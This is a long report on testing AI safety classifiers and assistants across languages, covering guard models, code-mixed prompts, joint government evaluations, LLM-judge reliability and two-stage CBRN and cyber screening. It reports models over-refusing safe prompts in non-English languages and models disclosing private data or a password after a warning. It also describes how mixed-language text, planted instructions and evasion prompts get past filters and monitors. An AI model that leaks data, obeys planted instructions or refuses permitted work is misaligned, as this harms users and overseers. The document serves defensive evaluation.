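Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 on 17 datasets from eight collections, counting each language of three Singaporean benchmarks as a separate dataset. The other five collections are an internal test set and four public English sets. LionGuard 2 beat all six commercial and open classifiers it was compared with on the three Singaporean benchmarks in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. The team did not compare it with Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, which both scored higher than LionGuard 2 on RabakBench in Malay. Results on the English sets were mixed. LionGuard 2 caught all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, but its F1 of 70.5 on OpenAI's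 moderation set was lower than all six rivals' scores.

LionGuard 2's RabakBench scores deserve particular caution. The same three language models labelled both its training data and RabakBench, under the same policy, and both collections draw on Singaporean forums. If those models consistently mislabel some Singlish expression, LionGuard 2 would learn the mistake in training and be marked correct for repeating it in the test. The same four researchers also wrote both papers. A test by another team, on Singlish it had collected and labelled itself, would be much stronger evidence.

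Tan and colleagues also made five noisy copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench by randomly changing capitals, punctuation and spelling. LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI Moderation's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The original LionGuard's F1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2. Like some of the Granite Guardian models, it probably flagged more texts because they looked odd, which raises F1 when three quarters of the texts are unsafe. The same behaviour could partly explain why LionGuard 2's F1 fell so little, but the team didn't report false positives separately.

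The most independent test is a set of 391 queries written and labelled by native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It includes harmless queries with alarming words, and the writers could mix languages. LionGuard 2 classified 85.5% correctly in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay, the best or close to the best results by any measure in the comparison. In Tamil it classified 40.7% correctly. Since 72 of the 108 Tamil queries were unsafe, flagging every one would have been correct 66.7% of the time.

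Poor translations can't fully explain LionGuard 2's weakness in Tamil, because it also failed on Tamil that people had written. All the embedding models the team tried did worse in Tamil than in Chinese. The team tried to fix this by having GPT-4o mini translate their Singlish training texts, but this made the Tamil results worse. Training on Singlish with its Malay and Tamil translations gave an F1 of 23.1 on RabakBench's Tamil part, compared with 50.9 for Singlish alone and 66.5 for the final mix of Singlish and English. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini softened offensive texts or got their meaning wrong.

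### Mixed by people, mixed by models

A tester who lacks natural mixed text can ask a language model to write it, but the result may not resemble how people talk. Bilingual speakers follow rules when they mix languages. They usually take the grammar from one language and add words from the other, and they tend to switch where the word order works in both. They also avoid attaching an ending from one language to a root from the other, as in "eatiendo", which combines English "eat" with a Spanish verb ending. According to Gupta and colleagues, models asked to "act as a bilingual speaker" often mix unnaturally or revert to English, while models told where they may switch produce text that people find more natural.

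Rigid rules such as "replace every noun with its English translation" are still useful for testing because they let testers control how much of the text changes. But a classifier's errors on such text might never occur with real customers. The text could also be too easy to classify. If the model leaves "home address" in English and changes only the words around it, the classifier can rely on that English phrase alone.

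*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) includes a large collection of prompts that mix languages naturally. Students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote more than 20,000 prompts for image generators, in whatever language or mixture they liked. One student asked for a group of "dabbobi", the Hausa word for animals, on a ranch in Kano state. The researchers ran two classifiers on the mixed prompts as written, then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the classifiers again.

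| Share of prompts (%) | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97 | 74.10 |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13 | 5.27 |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33 | 15.66 |

A prompt can only go from unsafe to safe if ShieldGemma flags the English version. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13 + 3.33 = 5.46% of the English versions, so at most 5.46% of prompts could have changed in this way, and 2.13% did. That is about 39% of the prompts it flagged in English (2.13/5.46), a figure Rastogi and colleagues also report. For Perspective, the share is about 25%.

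Those larger figures leave out prompts that were flagged only in mixed form. About 32% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in mixed form were ones it judged safe in English. Overall, it flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% in mixed form, and Perspective flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing therefore changed which prompts the classifiers flagged much more than how many. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixed prompts get past filters that would catch them in English. Some do, but their table is nearly as strong evidence that filters flag mixed prompts they would allow in English. For example, the classifier called a prompt for a man holding an "igiya" unsafe, but judged it safe when "igiya" was translated as "rope".

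No one labelled the text of these prompts as allowed or disallowed, so the comparison gives flip rates but not error rates. The organisers had encouraged students to write prompts that look harmless but lead to offensive images, so "safe" may often have been the right decision. But ShieldGemma is also known to miss many unsafe texts. Its F1 of 31.9 on RabakBench's Chinese texts implies that it caught only 19% to 25% of the unsafe ones, though its narrower policy accounts for some of those misses. The comparison also had no placebo, and awkward translations may account for some of the flips.

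### Translating the query first

A bank with a good English classifier could translate every query into English before screening it. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a system of this kind for 132 languages. One program identifies the language, a translation model translates any non-English text into English, and a classifier with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment and gives a label.

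The classifier was right on 97.2% of 500 English test texts and 70.4% of their translations across all 132 languages. Because the texts and labels were the same, the drop of almost 27 points mostly reflects translation errors, either into the other language or back into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan had trained the translation model further to cover more languages, but its output still matched the reference translations much less closely in the added languages.

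Translation didn't always beat reading the original. Llama Guard 3 8B, which takes text in any language directly, scored 92.4% in English, below X-Guard. But it scored 87.2% in French against X-Guard's 70.4%, and it also did better in Spanish and Italian. X-Guard did better in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai. Modern software translates French well, so X-Guard's French result probably reflects its particular translator, and a better one might close the gap.

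Mixed text poses a further difficulty, because the system has to identify a language before it can translate. It would probably recognise "Maria Keller stay where ah?" as English and send it to the classifier unchanged. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested 100 mixed-language prompts, of which X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 8B 62%, but they built the prompts from a template. For the rest of their test data, a language model wrote the 500 texts, a panel of models labelled them and Google's software translated them. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well X-Guard would handle what people write in any of the 132 languages, let alone in a mixture.

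### Training on a few well-chosen languages

The other remedy is to train one classifier that needs no translation when in use. Collecting training data in a hundred languages would be expensive, so Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, looked for a small set of languages that could represent the rest. They started with XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages.

1. They translated one set of prompts into all 100 languages.
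2. For each language, they averaged XLM-R's internal numbers over the translated prompts, which gave the language a position in a shared space.
3. They grouped the languages into eight clusters by position. Languages with a similar script, vocabulary or grammar tend to be close together.
4. They chose one or two languages with plentiful data from each cluster, 13 in total, including English, Chinese, Tamil and Swahili.
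5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English training examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R on all 13 versions.

Training in one language is meant to improve the classifier in neighbouring languages too. Bansal and Mishra tested this on 11 languages that have less data and were left out of training, such as Hausa, Marathi and Javanese. They report that CREST, with about 0.5 billion parameters, beats guards of similar size and competes with some at least five times larger.

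CREST relies on machine-translated training data, which made LionGuard 2 perform worse, but the two results may be compatible. Bansal and Mishra translated mostly standard English and chose different translation software for different languages, while Tan and colleagues had one model translate Singlish slang. CREST's training also adjusts the whole language model, whereas LionGuard 2's embeddings stay fixed.

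But the tests may also overstate CREST's performance. The non-English parts of all six main test sets are machine translations, like its training data. Translated text is often more literal and uniform than what native speakers write, so a classifier trained on it could do well on other translations but struggle with real queries. LionGuard 2's Tamil score fell from 66.6 on translated RabakBench texts to 41.1 on queries written by native speakers. The two scores use slightly different versions of F1, and the native speakers' queries were meant to be tricky, so translation probably explains only part of the drop.

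The clusters help little with mixed text, because the method assigns each language to one cluster and a Singlish sentence mixes languages from several clusters. CREST's training data includes English, Chinese and Tamil, but in separate texts. A bank could easily test whether that is enough with RabakBench's 1,341 Singlish texts. At modest cost, it could also collect a few hundred mixed-language queries from its own customers, mostly ones its policy permits, and have people who speak that mixture label them.

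## Whole systems tested in many languages

The tests of RabakBench and CREST scored a classifier's label. The bank's customer sees only the assistant's final answer, which several large multilingual tests score instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in an issue brief that weaker safety outside English could come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, so testers need to test the model and the finished product separately.

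### Refusals, misunderstandings and unusable answers

Suppose an unverified caller asks the bank's assistant in Swahili for Maria Keller's home address. The table gives five possible answers, translated into English, and two simple ways of scoring them.

| Answer | What happened | Discloses the address? | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share a customer's address." | Refusal under the policy | No | Yes |
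| "I can't help in Swahili." | Refusal because of the language | No | Yes |
| The address of the Keller Road branch | Misunderstanding | No | No |
| Incoherent text | Unusable answer | No | No |
| "Privacy matters to us. She lives at 12 Mill Road." | Disclosure after a warning | Yes | No |

A tester who counts disclosures would score the first four answers as safe, although only the first shows that the assistant applied the policy. An assistant that understood no Swahili would get a perfect score, and its score could fall as its Swahili improved. A tester who counts refusals instead would avoid some of these errors but would still score the second answer as a success.

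*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, deals with the problem by also reporting the share of prompts that the model understood. It uses two harm rates: harmful answers as a share of all prompts, and harmful answers as a share of the prompts the model didn't refuse. The choice of rate can change which model looks safer. For example, if each model gets 100 prompts, model A might refuse 80 and give 10 harmful answers, while model B refuses 20 and gives 20 harmful answers. The first rate is then 10% for A and 20% for B, so A looks safer. The second is 50% for A and 25% for B, so B looks safer. The first rate matters more for the bank because it measures how many addresses get out for a given number of attempts.

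Testing permitted queries in the same language helps to distinguish caution from a failure to understand the language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models would call a tool to fetch a web page, first for a harmful request and then for a harmless summary of the same page. In every language tested, the models still called the tool for most harmless requests. They called it for harmful requests more often than in English, so the gap between the two rates shrank. If they had failed to understand the language, they should have called the tool less often for harmless requests.

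A model can get worse outside English by refusing fewer harmful requests or by refusing more safe ones, and a single score that combines permitted and forbidden prompts would hide the difference. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), one model refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. Another refused harmful requests at a fairly steady rate across languages, but its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages.

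### Two models in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

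The English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless: 251 on deliberate evasion, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The partners report over 6,000 new translations, made by people or software and checked by native speakers. An LLM judge and then a human annotator labelled each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not, and as a refusal or not. When they disagreed, the human's label counted.

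In French, the models refused about 60% of all prompts, but over 90% of their answers were acceptable on the two test sets whose prompts did not deliberately try to evade screening. Many acceptable answers were not refusals but gave general information or a legal alternative.

Vij and colleagues anonymized the models in their results. Model A's mean acceptability was 85.1%, with scores above 80% in every language with a reported total. Model B averaged 73.7% and stayed above 60%. English was usually slightly ahead, and the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so a shortage of training text can't be the only reason for the gap.

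Some differences between subjects were larger. The models did best on intellectual property in most languages and worst on deliberate evasion, where at least one of them fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with Model A about 8 percentage points below the best language and Model B about 14. Some of the English answers opened with a warning but then gave the information. A model that writes a language well may be able to disclose more information in it, but the exercise didn't test this.

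Several answers were safe by accident. In one French test, the model was instructed not to discuss space travel. It avoided the subject only because it misread a question about a moon landing as one about the world's largest country. In Telugu, the model answered a question about a named man's family with an incoherent biography of a film star, then switched to English and described an American actress. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for cases they couldn't assess, and Vij and colleagues recommend more specific labels for gibberish, invented content and answers in the wrong language.

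Answers in the wrong language were common for prompts in Cantonese, which neither model officially supports. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. If a bank put an English-only classifier after this model, the classifier could screen the half answered in English, so it would seem more useful for Cantonese prompts than it would be with a model that answered in Cantonese.

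The languages also weren't tested on the same prompts. The Cantonese set had only 148 of the 699 prompts, on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi set had 248. Neither included the deliberate evasion prompts on which the other languages did worst. Vij and colleagues say they may have left languages with partial sets out of the headline figures, and they report each of these languages' results in its own chapter.

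The Farsi chapter compares two models' Farsi and English answers to 248 prompts, which gives 496 pairs. In 21 pairs, only the English answer was acceptable. In most of these, the Farsi answer was generally safe but included one unsafe detail. The Cantonese annotator found that failures only in Cantonese were about as common as failures only in English.

The country can matter as well as the language. The Cantonese annotator worked in Canada and judged the answers by Canadian law. Some prompts meant to test copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping someone copy it was no longer a failure. A bank that operates in several countries has the same problem if its access policy follows local privacy law, because a prompt may need a new label even when the translation preserves its meaning.

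### LLM judges and human annotators

The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. These rates are as large as many of the safety differences the exercise was meant to detect. If the judge's errors in Japanese are mostly in the same direction, they could create or hide the entire safety gap between Japanese and English in a test scored only by the judge.

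It isn't entirely clear what the 8.3% figure for French measures. In the French chapter, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed in 8% on whether an answer was a refusal. The 8.3% looks closer to the rate of disagreement about refusals than about safety, so the judge may have been better at recognising unsafe French answers than the headline figure suggests.

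The judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One model's answer gave detailed instructions for having a named person's hair tested for DNA, along with advice to consult a professional. The judge accepted it because of the advice, but the annotator rejected it because the detail encouraged the test. The judge also scored another model's French answer as safe, although it contained a refusal to reveal a password, followed by the password itself and a claim that this was not the password.

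Other mistakes depended on the language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. English refusals usually open with "I cannot", while the Farsi ones often explained first and declined later, or offered a lawful alternative without saying no. A blunt refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, and the training text may reflect this. The judge also accepted the English version of a story, whose hero had a Western name, but not the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

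An automatic scorer's technical limits can have a similar effect. *AfriGuard* (2026) scored answers in ten African languages with an existing refusal detector, which found few refusals of unsafe prompts, and with its own evaluator, which found more. The existing detector had no specific training in African languages and could process only 512 tokens, so it may have missed refusals near the end of long answers. The models could therefore have looked less safe in these languages partly because the detector was worse at processing them.

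The human labels need checking too. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. They also seem to have applied the rules differently. The Cantonese annotator read the guidelines as allowing detailed help with a warning, but not a harmless answer that failed to mention an ethical problem. The annotator who rejected the answer about the DNA test used nearly the opposite rule. Such disagreements would appear in the results as differences between languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, which is reassuring, but a second annotator for each language would be a better check.

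### Agents in nine languages

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the next joint exercise, which gave models tools and asked them to complete tasks. Singapore again led the multilingual part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part included Hindi in place of Cantonese and Malay. The agents had few safeguards beyond the models' own training, and their tools only simulated the actions.

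Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a document or web page contained a planted instruction, as in LinguaGuardBench. A third group was harmless but easy to handle unsafely. For example, an agent might have to post a file of messages, one of which contained a password, or send information to a person whose name matched several contacts. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask which contact the user meant.

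The pass rate in English was about 40% across both models, slightly higher than the overall average of about 35%, but English was ahead only for Model A, a large closed-weight model. Model A's pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across the nine languages, with a mean of 46%. Pass rates for Model B, a smaller open-weight model, ranged from 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. No language was consistently safer across both risks and all three kinds of task.

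The dataset is too small to rank the languages. Each model had 156 tasks per language, so a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks. At a pass rate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. Comparing languages on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but each model attempted each task only once per language. Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

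The pass rate also measures more than safety. In the chat exercise, a model that misunderstood a question could get credit for a harmless answer. For agents, incompetence often counted against the model, because it failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry out one of the easily mishandled tasks. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. The total used to calculate the rate also includes tasks the annotators couldn't assess. A pass rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something harmful in the other 60%.

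Incompetence could still help an agent in some tasks. Agents sometimes passed because they copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. A more capable agent might have understood and obeyed it.

Translation added another source of failure. The partners translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, so the tool stopped working. At the bank, a Hindi request might spell Maria Keller's name in Devanagari script while the customer records have it in Latin letters. The lookup would find nothing, and an assistant that failed to recognize the request as forbidden would appear to have protected the address. If Maria Keller herself had asked after passing the identity check, the same error would look like a wrongful refusal.

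Seah and colleagues used two LLM judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The highest rates were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they sometimes passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while the annotators failed it for what it had already done. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

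These rates are higher than in the chat exercise, but the tasks are harder to judge, the models differ, and the annotation method changed. After feedback on the earlier exercise, the organisers kept the judges' labels off the main annotation sheet so that they wouldn't influence annotators. If the earlier annotators had leaned towards those labels, the disagreement in that exercise would have been too low.

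The judges had to decide whether each task was malicious as well as assess the agent's behaviour, and in one case they wrongly classified a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless. This mistake is easy to fix because the testers already knew which tasks were malicious. France's team wrote an alternative instruction that doesn't ask the judge to decide this, and tried it on a different model. A bank's tester can likewise tell the judge that the caller is unverified and that the correct response is to withhold the address.

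### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An average failure rate combines several causes. A model might do badly in Swahili because it's unsafe in every language, because it handles Swahili poorly, or because a few prompts work differently in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam boards use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty, even if students answered different questions. Here the models are the students, and a safe response is a correct answer.

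Zhang and colleagues started from 315 English prompts and their translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran each of the 3,150 texts ten times on 61 model configurations, for about 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run with four different settings for randomness. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, scored the responses, and the formula then estimates the probability of a safe one:

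P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean the following.

- θ is the model's general robustness.
- δ is how much better or worse that model does in this language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English, where a difficult prompt is one that models tend to answer unsafely.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds for all models and prompts.
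- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so a hypothetical model with θ = 2 has a σ(1.5), or 82%, probability of responding safely to a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0.5. If Swahili has γ = 0.3 and the model's δ is zero, the probability falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. If the prompt also has τ = 1.2 in Swahili, it falls to σ(0), or 50%. A team that saw only the drop from 82% to 50% might collect more Swahili training data, although most of the drop is specific to this prompt.

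The responses alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because raising γ by 0.3 and lowering every τ in that language by 0.3 gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave most alike in all languages, kept their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of τ are small too. In simulations, this method usually found suitable prompts. But when half of all prompts had a gap and every gap went in the same direction, 60% of the chosen prompts had one, which is worse than choosing at random. In the real data, the estimated gaps go in both directions, which is a more favourable case, but these estimates depend on the same method.

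The choice of reference language also affects which prompts show the largest gaps. When the team replaced English with each of the other languages, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps had an average overlap equivalent to about 55 shared prompts. That is far more than chance would produce, but low enough that any single prompt's place on the list is uncertain.

The formula predicted unseen results well, with an AUC of 0.940. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Without τ, the AUC fell to 0.888, so the prompt-specific gaps contain useful information. For a new family of models, however, the formula scored 0.834, while looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language scored 0.863.

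### Models that fail more in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English rather than in a low-resource language. These were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of Anthropic's five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many of the GPT models followed the expected pattern and did worst in a low-resource language, either Swahili or Javanese.

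The count of 22 overstates the evidence, because changing a model's randomness setting doesn't produce an independent model. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per base model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English, a similar share of a much smaller sample.

The team tested whether Grok gave fewer useful answers to harmful prompts in Bengali because it understood the language less well. A second language model sorted Grok's safe responses into real refusals and misunderstandings. It classified 2.2% as misunderstandings, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than 1%. English remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 prompts and responses from the affected configurations and found that the English responses complied in detail where the others briefly refused.

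The result held in a second collection of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. This group no longer included eight of the Grok configurations but had gained eight GPT configurations. The first set of prompts is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole effect, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't have an explanation for the poor results in English. They doubt that the cause is prompts first written in English losing some of their force in translation, partly because the second collection used a different translation method.

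Their judge agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 responses, better than the judge in the joint exercise. Both evaluators belonged to the research team and relied on Google Translate for languages other than Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Even a good judge leaves some uncertainty when failures are rare. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, the measured failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Using different judges to compare models or languages could therefore produce a difference of several percentage points even where safety is the same.

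Responses in low-resource languages also varied more from run to run. The joint exercises reported one run per language, so their results should be noisiest in the languages where people know least about how the models behave.

### How a mistranslation creates or hides a failure

A bad translation can make the assistant look worse or better, depending on how the tester scores the answer. Suppose a translator turns the forbidden question about Maria Keller's address into a question about the Keller Road branch, and the assistant correctly gives the branch's address. If the judge requires a refusal, it wrongly records a failure. If it checks only for a customer's address, it records a success, even though the assistant was never asked the forbidden question in that language.

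In Zhang and colleagues' study, native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have notable problems, 11% in total, although the dataset's creators had said that native speakers wrote the translations. One translation turned a question about starting a car without its key into a question about warming the car up. The judge's scale makes such errors more serious because it has grades for refusals and for degrees of harmful help, but none for a good answer to a harmless question. The scale causes the same problem for some of the English originals, since a language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless.

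Bad translations explain few of the gaps overall, since translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. They mattered more among the 50 prompts with the largest gaps, 6 of which had translations rated poor or unintelligible, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

Good translations can also change how a prompt works. The native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or identity numbers that mean little elsewhere. Others sounded less threatening, or more formal or casual, than in English. The sample is small, and the gaps for the other 18 prompts had no such explanation. Back-translation, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger used for Swahili and Amharic, would probably miss these mismatches.

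Zhang and colleagues suggest using large values of τ to find prompts that need repair. This is an efficient way to start. Reading the top 50 of the 945 prompts, about 5%, would have found 15% of the poor translations but missed the other 34. If the bank relies on translated test prompts, it still needs native speakers to read all of them.

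## Access screening for chemical, biological and cyber requests

The native speakers who check the bank's translated prompts need to know the language and the bank's rule. Reviewers of prompts about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking also need to know the technical subject, and the developer may not be allowed to show them the prompts. The right decision also depends heavily on who is asking, because a security engineer proving that her employer's software has a flaw wants much the same help as an intruder.

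### Who may ask what

Developers use tiered access, in which the public version of a model declines some requests that approved users are allowed to make. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI has one programme for life-science organisations and another, called Daybreak, for cybersecurity. Daybreak became more important when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By November, OpenAI's help page listed three levels of access.

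- Standard access covers secure coding, code review and similar work.
- Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defensive work, such as analysing malicious software.
- Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, adds models trained for cyber work. It covers penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

The correct decision depends on the model and the request's settings as well as the user's level. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, but not on Astra, and approval has no effect until Daybreak is switched on for the request. One engineer could send the same sentence twice and correctly get two different decisions. A tester has to record the level, model and setting for each seed prompt, just as the bank's tester records whether the caller is verified. The labels also go out of date. In June, OpenAI described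 three levels built around a single general model, GPT-5.5. The November page had ten rows of models, each with its own rule for each level.

Anthropic offers the same model weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it reserves for vetted partners that defend critical software, and as Claude Fable 5, which it releases to everyone with extra safeguards. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they do. A false alarm might therefore produce a weaker answer instead of a block, and a tester who counted only blocks would miss it.

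Allowed and blocked requests can be very similar. The newsletter author thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of the same name will help any user look for security flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It blocks the same search in a compiled binary, the machine-readable file made from that text, because attackers more often work that way.

### Two layers of screening

OpenAI and Anthropic both screen in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags it, a slower guard model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Some of the fast classifiers read the model's internal numbers, as the probes in *Latent Undertow* did. According to the security company NeuralTrust,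 Anthropic's Opus 5 has a similar design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model reviews what the probe flags.

A disallowed request has to be caught twice, so the recall of the whole system is the product of the two stages:

recall = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of disallowed requests that the first stage passes on and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage blocks. If r₁ is 98% and r₂ is 97%, recall is 95%. If r₁ falls to 80% in some language, recall falls to about 78%, even if the second stage reads that language perfectly. The false positive rate is a product too. If the first stage flags 5% of permitted requests and the second blocks 20% of those, the service blocks 1%. Testers therefore need each stage's results by language, because the final decision doesn't show which stage made the mistake.

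The model's own refusals are another layer of screening. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as removing the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. With Blue, Sol's completion rate rose from 5% to 90% on requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, so the guardrails had been responsible for most of those blocks. On a set of more advanced requests, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, so even without the guardrails, the model's refusals stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% of the same advanced set.

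Sending translations of the advanced requests to the public version of Sol would therefore be a poor test of the classifiers. The tester would need the classifiers' own decisions, which outsiders usually can't see.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The fullest public guidance on testing these subjects in many languages is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum's members are AI developers, so the brief is largely written by the industry for its own use. The developer practices mentioned in another Forum report are also mostly those of its members.

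According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests of CBRN and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English. It calls the resulting weaknesses multilingual when translation, dialect, script, language mixing or a shortage of training text changes how a model behaves, and multicultural when the same answer is harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, an answer that adds little risk elsewhere may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The Forum warns that people can deliberately exploit both kinds of weakness.

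The evidence that safety training can degrade outside English is mixed. The brief cites Zhang and colleagues' study for this claim, but many of the model configurations in that study did worst in English. For cultural weaknesses, the Forum relies on an exercise in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes from language models. Stereotypes are very different from laboratory or hacking advice, and the Forum acknowledges that more work is needed on how cultural weaknesses affect CBRN and cyber risks.

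The tests already described support much of the Forum's practical advice. The Forum recommends commissioning native speakers who know the subject, and warns against relying only on machine-translated English prompts. It also recommends that developers validate LLM judges separately in each language, which the joint government exercises showed was necessary, and that they report results by language, type of harm and disagreement between raters instead of giving a single overall score.

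The Forum also wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone beyond what they could do without it. Checking whether a classifier followed its policy doesn't measure this. A routine laboratory explanation may add little for someone who reads English, because textbooks already contain it, but more for someone whose language has no such textbooks. The Forum therefore calls for a baseline in each language, including what a web search in that language finds. A realistic baseline would also have to include free translation software, which gives people without such textbooks access to much of the English material.

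No developer can test thousands of languages thoroughly, so the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get the full set of tests, a second group would get basic tests, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and some research funding. Developers would assign languages to tiers by number of speakers, language family, script, available data and where threats are likely. These criteria conflict when a low-resource language has few speakers but screening is expected to be weak in it. The Forum partly resolves this by asking developers to cover more languages when they test for deliberate evasion.

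The brief doesn't specify which languages belong in each tier, how many prompts to use, what error rate is acceptable or when to move a language up a tier, so two developers could follow it and produce results that aren't comparable. It leaves standards for disclosing results, language-specific baselines and the training of enough experts to future work.

### Results by language in system cards

One would expect to find results by language in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. The text of the sections on model safety, robustness and safeguards in OpenAI's Astra card describes no result for any particular language. It also describes no test of ordinary misspellings or paraphrases, though OpenAI tested deliberate evasion extensively and reports that Astra resists it better than Sol. Two months earlier, the brief from the Forum, of which OpenAI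 is a founding member, had recommended reporting results by language.

OpenAI tested its two-stage monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. Some of the real traffic may well have been in languages other than English, but a single score for all the prompts would barely drop if the monitor did poorly on those. If one in 20 disallowed prompts were in another language and the monitor caught only half of them, overall recall would fall from 95% to about 93%.

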